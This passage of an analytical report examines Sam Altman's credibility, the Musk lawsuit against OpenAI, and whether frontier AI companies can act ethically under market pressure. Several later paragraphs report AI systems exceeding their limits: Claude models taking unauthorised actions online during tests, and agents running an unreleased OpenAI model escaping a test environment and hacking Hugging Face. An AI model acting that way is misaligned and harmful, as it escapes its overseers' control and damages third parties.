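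Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow had found many smaller episodes rather than a single "smoking gun". Some are trivial. For example, Altman apparently told colleagues that he was a champion table tennis player, but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. (Altman said he was probably joking.) Others would matter a lot if true, including allegations that he concealed financial interests and misled directors and executives about the safety testing a product required. Such a list is persuasive only if its items are sound and independent of one another, and readers can't check those that come from unnamed people.

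In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Altman's firing, gave its findings only in oral briefings. The public got an 800-word press release from OpenAI that described a breakdown in trust, whereas WilmerHale's earlier investigations of Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages. Altman told Farrow he believed that everyone who later joined the board had received the briefing. One anonymous person with direct knowledge called that a lie, but Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. A written report would have made it unnecessary to weigh that person's word against Altman's.

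Altman attributed the complaints to a tendency to please people and avoid conflict. He said this had caused him problems earlier in his career and that he was moving past it. He also thought the same trait had helped OpenAI grow, because he could unite people who wanted different things. Uniting such people is much of a founder's job. Altman's position on regulation changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025, but he says he had to adapt to new circumstances, and people can do that honestly.

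His defenders can also point out that his competitors have worked hard to discredit him. Farrow spent months checking lurid claims that rivals were spreading about Altman's private life, in some cases through intermediaries paid by Elon Musk, and found no evidence for them. He had heard prominent executives repeat these claims as fact, so the number of people in Silicon Valley who believe something bad about Altman is a poor guide to whether it is true. Farrow did not think Altman was especially Machiavellian, but he did think Altman could move between versions of reality without much discomfort. Most of Farrow's sources said they could not rely on what Altman said.

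### Testimony under oath

Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, had sued Altman, Brockman and the company in August 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission for profit. By the time the case reached a federal court in Oakland in April 2026, he was seeking about $150 billion for an OpenAI nonprofit and the removal of both men, according to DW. Musk also ran a competing AI company, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he sued mainly to damage a rival.

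The most specific testimony against Altman came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Altman told her the company's lawyers had approved skipping certain safety procedures for a new model. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. When asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she said "not always" after a long pause. She also agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another.

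Murati has since founded her own AI company, but she was hardly an ally of Musk. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that she also recalled him "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Her account is sworn and first-hand, and it concerns a particular statement on safety, so it is better evidence for Samuel's thesis than anything Samuel had in May 2024. It is less clear whether Altman knew at the time that what he told her was false.

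Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, preferred to ask about Altman's character in general. He cited a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and told the court that seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy. These were opinions that an opponent had selected. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Futurism reported that Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to "yes" when Molo pressed him. The exchange made for awkward headlines, but a cautious person could easily answer "I believe so".

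Altman rejected the witnesses' description of him. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Fortune (2026). He also attacked Musk's motives. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports him saying that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. The Daily Journal reported that Altman answered the charge that he had betrayed the charity by telling the court that OpenAI had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world. If he is right, this is a serious answer to Musk's lawsuit, but it does not address Murati's criticism of him.

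On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

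The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations or broken their promises to him. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that observers had expected the outcome to depend on whether the jury believed Musk or Altman. Because the jury decided the case on the time limit, the verdict does not establish whether Altman told the truth. PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

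## Whether a big AI company can be run ethically

On August 5, 2024, in *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*, Samuel argued that the problem extends beyond Altman's character to the market, which would put the same pressure on a better chief executive. Her main example was Anthropic, which was lobbying that summer to change a California safety bill. Website owners were also complaining that Anthropic took their data without permission, and competition regulators were examining its deals with Amazon and Google. Samuel concluded that governments had to change the industry's incentives.

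### The argument from incentives

Samuel started from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers that lists three motives for building large models. The economic motive is that developers can predict fairly well how much a model will improve as they spend more on it, so the investment is safer than most research. The scientific motive is that many kinds of study need large models, and the prestige motive is that an impressive model attracts staff and customers. The researchers warned that these motives could lead companies to deploy models "despite high uncertainty" about what the models could do. They suggested new forms of governance, such as board members who represent civil society, and thought governments might have to turn good practice into law.

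The researchers wrote of strong incentives and did not say that nobody could resist them. Samuel's conclusion goes further, and her reasoning comes to something like this:

1. Building frontier models costs so much that a company depends on investors and customers.
2. Investors and customers reward whoever releases the most capable models first.
3. Behaving ethically often means waiting, paying more or turning money down.
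4. A company that does this while its rivals don't will lose the money and staff it needs to stay at the frontier.
5. A company that wants to stay there will therefore end up putting commercial interests before ethics, unless someone outside changes the incentives.

The first premise has become truer. The 2022 paper put the cost of training a frontier model at $1 million to $10 million, while California's 2024 bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million. The fourth premise is more doubtful, because some customers will pay for caution.

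Samuel doesn't use game theory, but a small example shows how the fourth premise could trap even well-meaning companies. Each of two companies can either wait until a model is properly tested or ship it early. The numbers, invented for this report, represent how well each company does.

| | B waits | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A ships early** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

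If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by shipping early. If B ships early, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by shipping early. A does better by shipping early in both cases, and the same is true for B. They therefore both ship early and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Now suppose a government imposes a fine of 2 on any company that ships early. Shipping early is then worth 2 if the rival waits and 0 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 3 and 1, so both companies wait. But if the government catches only half the offenders, the expected fine falls to 1 and a company has no reason to prefer waiting. The example leaves out that real companies compete year after year and can watch each other, which sometimes lets rivals cooperate without any fine.

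### Releasing models

The first incentive Samuel describes is the pressure to keep building and deploying models. Her evidence was Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of the most expensive models and let the state sue a company before any harm had happened. In a letter of July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written. It asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to rely mainly on making companies liable if a catastrophe occurred. Under its proposal, the state could act before a catastrophe only if a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about the plan, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Samuel thought it odd that a company so worried about catastrophes would want to weaken enforcement before one happened.

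Anthropic replied in the letter that safety research was too young for fixed rules. It had needed months to write its own safety policy and then found many ambiguities in it at the first product launch. This argument is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that would have had to obey the rules. But Anthropic also wrote that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks, which is much of Samuel's case.

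Legislators amended the bill on August 15, ten days after Samuel's article. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists Anthropic among the companies whose objections they were responding to. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Google, Meta and OpenAI had raised objections, Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

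A year later Anthropic (2025) endorsed the successor, SB 53, and KQED noted that it was the first large AI company to do so. Companies covered by SB 53 must publish a safety framework and follow it or face fines, but they decide most of what goes into it. They have 15 days to report a serious incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024 in place of 72 hours. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel". Anthropic's record on legislation is therefore better than Samuel's article suggested and better than its rivals', but the company fully supported only a law close to the one it had asked for.

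Anthropic's promise to pause is a harder test. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). It removed that commitment on February 24, 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This is close to the reasoning in the table. An executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

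Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, but many observers thought the company had broken its word, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. California's SB 53, which had been in force for less than eight weeks, gave the state no way to stop the change, because it lets a company rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version.

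Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic halted some training at the end of August 2026 after its Claude models took unauthorised actions online during tests, although it had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models until safety and security caught up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

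The November decision is evidence against the first incentive Samuel describes, since Anthropic gave up releases that its rivals could still make. But it may not have given up much, because Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) reports that training of the next model will begin in January 2027. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for AI systems that improve themselves, which suggests he doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

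### Taking data

The second incentive Samuel describes is to take text without asking, because a model needs enormous amounts of it. The news organisation Proof News reported in July 2024 that Anthropic and other companies had trained models on the Pile, a public dataset that includes subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos. YouTube's rules forbid harvesting its material this way. Anthropic replied that the subtitles were a very small part of the Pile, and that YouTube's terms covered direct use of the site, not use of a dataset someone else had compiled. That may be a sound legal defence, but it doesn't address the fact that nobody asked the people who made the videos for permission.

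A court later examined worse conduct by Anthropic. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the company could lawfully train models on books, but not build a permanent library out of more than seven million pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Investors had just valued the company at $183 billion, so the settlement cost less than 1% of its value, and it came about four years after the first downloads. A company that expects to pay such a small share of its value, years later, still has a strong reason to take the data first.

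But the same ruling weakens the claim that running a big AI company ethically is "impossible". Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books, which Alsup found lawful. Amodei had wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books properly, but the company could afford a lawful method.

### Taking money

The third incentive Samuel describes is to raise as much cash as possible. By August 2024, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google had committed $2 billion, and both also sold it computing power. She worried about how independent a company can be from giants it relies on for both money and computing power. Anthropic answered that these partnerships did not reduce the independence of its governance, and Britain's competition regulator found in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

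Anthropic's main protection from its investors is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. But when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders, the people the trust was supposed to restrain, could change its powers without the trustees' consent.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it described a structure that gives new shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's report that month. The trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven founders hold through a company they own carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

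This is a substantial answer to Samuel's fear that investors would take charge, but it mostly moves their power to the founders. Outsiders therefore have to trust seven people's judgement, and OpenAI's critics had come to regret that kind of trust. A company also still has to earn enough to train its next model, whatever its voting structure.

### "OpenAI as we knew it is dead"

Samuel applied the same argument to OpenAI in her September 2024 article *OpenAI as we knew it is dead*, which followed reports that the company planned to become an ordinary for-profit business. She wrote that the nonprofit board would lose control and that Altman, who had always stressed that he held no equity, would receive a stake worth billions. That week, Altman told employees that talk of a giant stake for him was "just not true".

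Neither change happened in that form. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Altman received no equity, and a later Forbes podcast, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?*, also described him as owning no stake.

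Samuel accurately conveyed what journalists knew of the plan, but she wrote as though it were settled. Her headline has held up better than the details. OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns, and *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) reports that the former research charity was worth $730 billion by October 2026. The foundation's control is also weaker in practice than on paper, because nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board and would have to overrule themselves. Pressure from two state governments seems to have saved the nonprofit's formal power, which fits the remedy Samuel had proposed in August.

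### Companies that say no

Two companies' bad behaviour cannot prove that no company could behave well, and Samuel had picked a summer when Anthropic looked unusually compromised. Her argument depends more on incentives than on the number of examples, but that means she needs the fourth premise, that a company that shows restraint loses its place at the frontier. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and uses Samuel's article as a reading, summarises it more cautiously as showing that voluntary governance can't solve coordination problems alone, and the evidence supports this version much better.

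Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case against the stronger claim. In early 2026 the company refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it in response. OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon. It said its contract contained similar limits, but Fortune quoted Altman in a headline as admitting that the "optics don't look good".

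A rival took the business that Anthropic had refused, as expected from the table. But some months later Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, according to ThePrint. A frontier company can evidently refuse one customer, even a government, without being ruined. It would be harder to refuse to offer something that every customer wants, such as a more capable model.

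Another objection is that Samuel compares Anthropic with an ideal company when she should compare it with a world without Anthropic. The company has long argued that some safety problems appear only in the most powerful models, so people who care about safety need to work where those models are. Carlsmith, who led research on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, left to join Anthropic. Anthropic can also set an example. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that safety frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

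Others who know Anthropic well are less reassured. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with some of this. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, a safer company at the frontier may still be taking risks that no private company has the right to take. Such a company could also do more good than it would by staying out of frontier AI, so this objection supports Anthropic's existence without really refuting Samuel's argument.

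### Altman's promise and Aronoff's objection

Altman now says he would put safety before the market. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (September 15, 2026), he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control it. In Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), Altman also said he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to stop development, and he called a share listing before 2027 "ill-timed".

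OpenAI had made some sacrifices by then. It paused training for two weeks in August, and Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash* reports that it delayed a major training run. But it did so after agents running an unreleased model escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. These decisions show that OpenAI will slow down after a public failure, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so for a risk only its own staff had noticed.

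The columnist Kate Aronoff thinks the public spends too much time on such statements. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026), she argued that technology executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) had similarly argued in April that the industry would demand scale and speed whoever led it.

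This is a fair criticism of much coverage of Altman, including some of Samuel's articles from May 2024, but by August she had largely reached the same view. Aronoff's point also has a limit, because while companies regulate themselves, the public depends on promises such as the one to devote 20% of computing power to safety research. The character of the person making those promises therefore matters a good deal, though better regulation would make it matter less.

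### What governments have done

Samuel wanted governments to change AI companies' financial incentives, and the European Union has gone furthest in doing so. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Based on ThePrint's annualised revenue figures, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI.

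A fine of that size might be worth paying to be first with a much better model. Losing access to the European market would hurt far more, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will use these powers. On December 4, Reuters relayed a report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies over the agents that escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

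The American approach relies more on the companies' consent. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered both the accord and Altman's remark that the world must accept some harm from AI, though not catastrophic risks. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

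An accord without penalties does not change the numbers in the table, so it is not Samuel's remedy. It could still help companies that are willing to wait if their rivals do, because auditors can tell them whether the others are keeping their word. The US government has stronger tools. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. That shows a government can stop a release. But companies can take a penalty into account only if they know in advance what will trigger it, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information on its framework for testing models.
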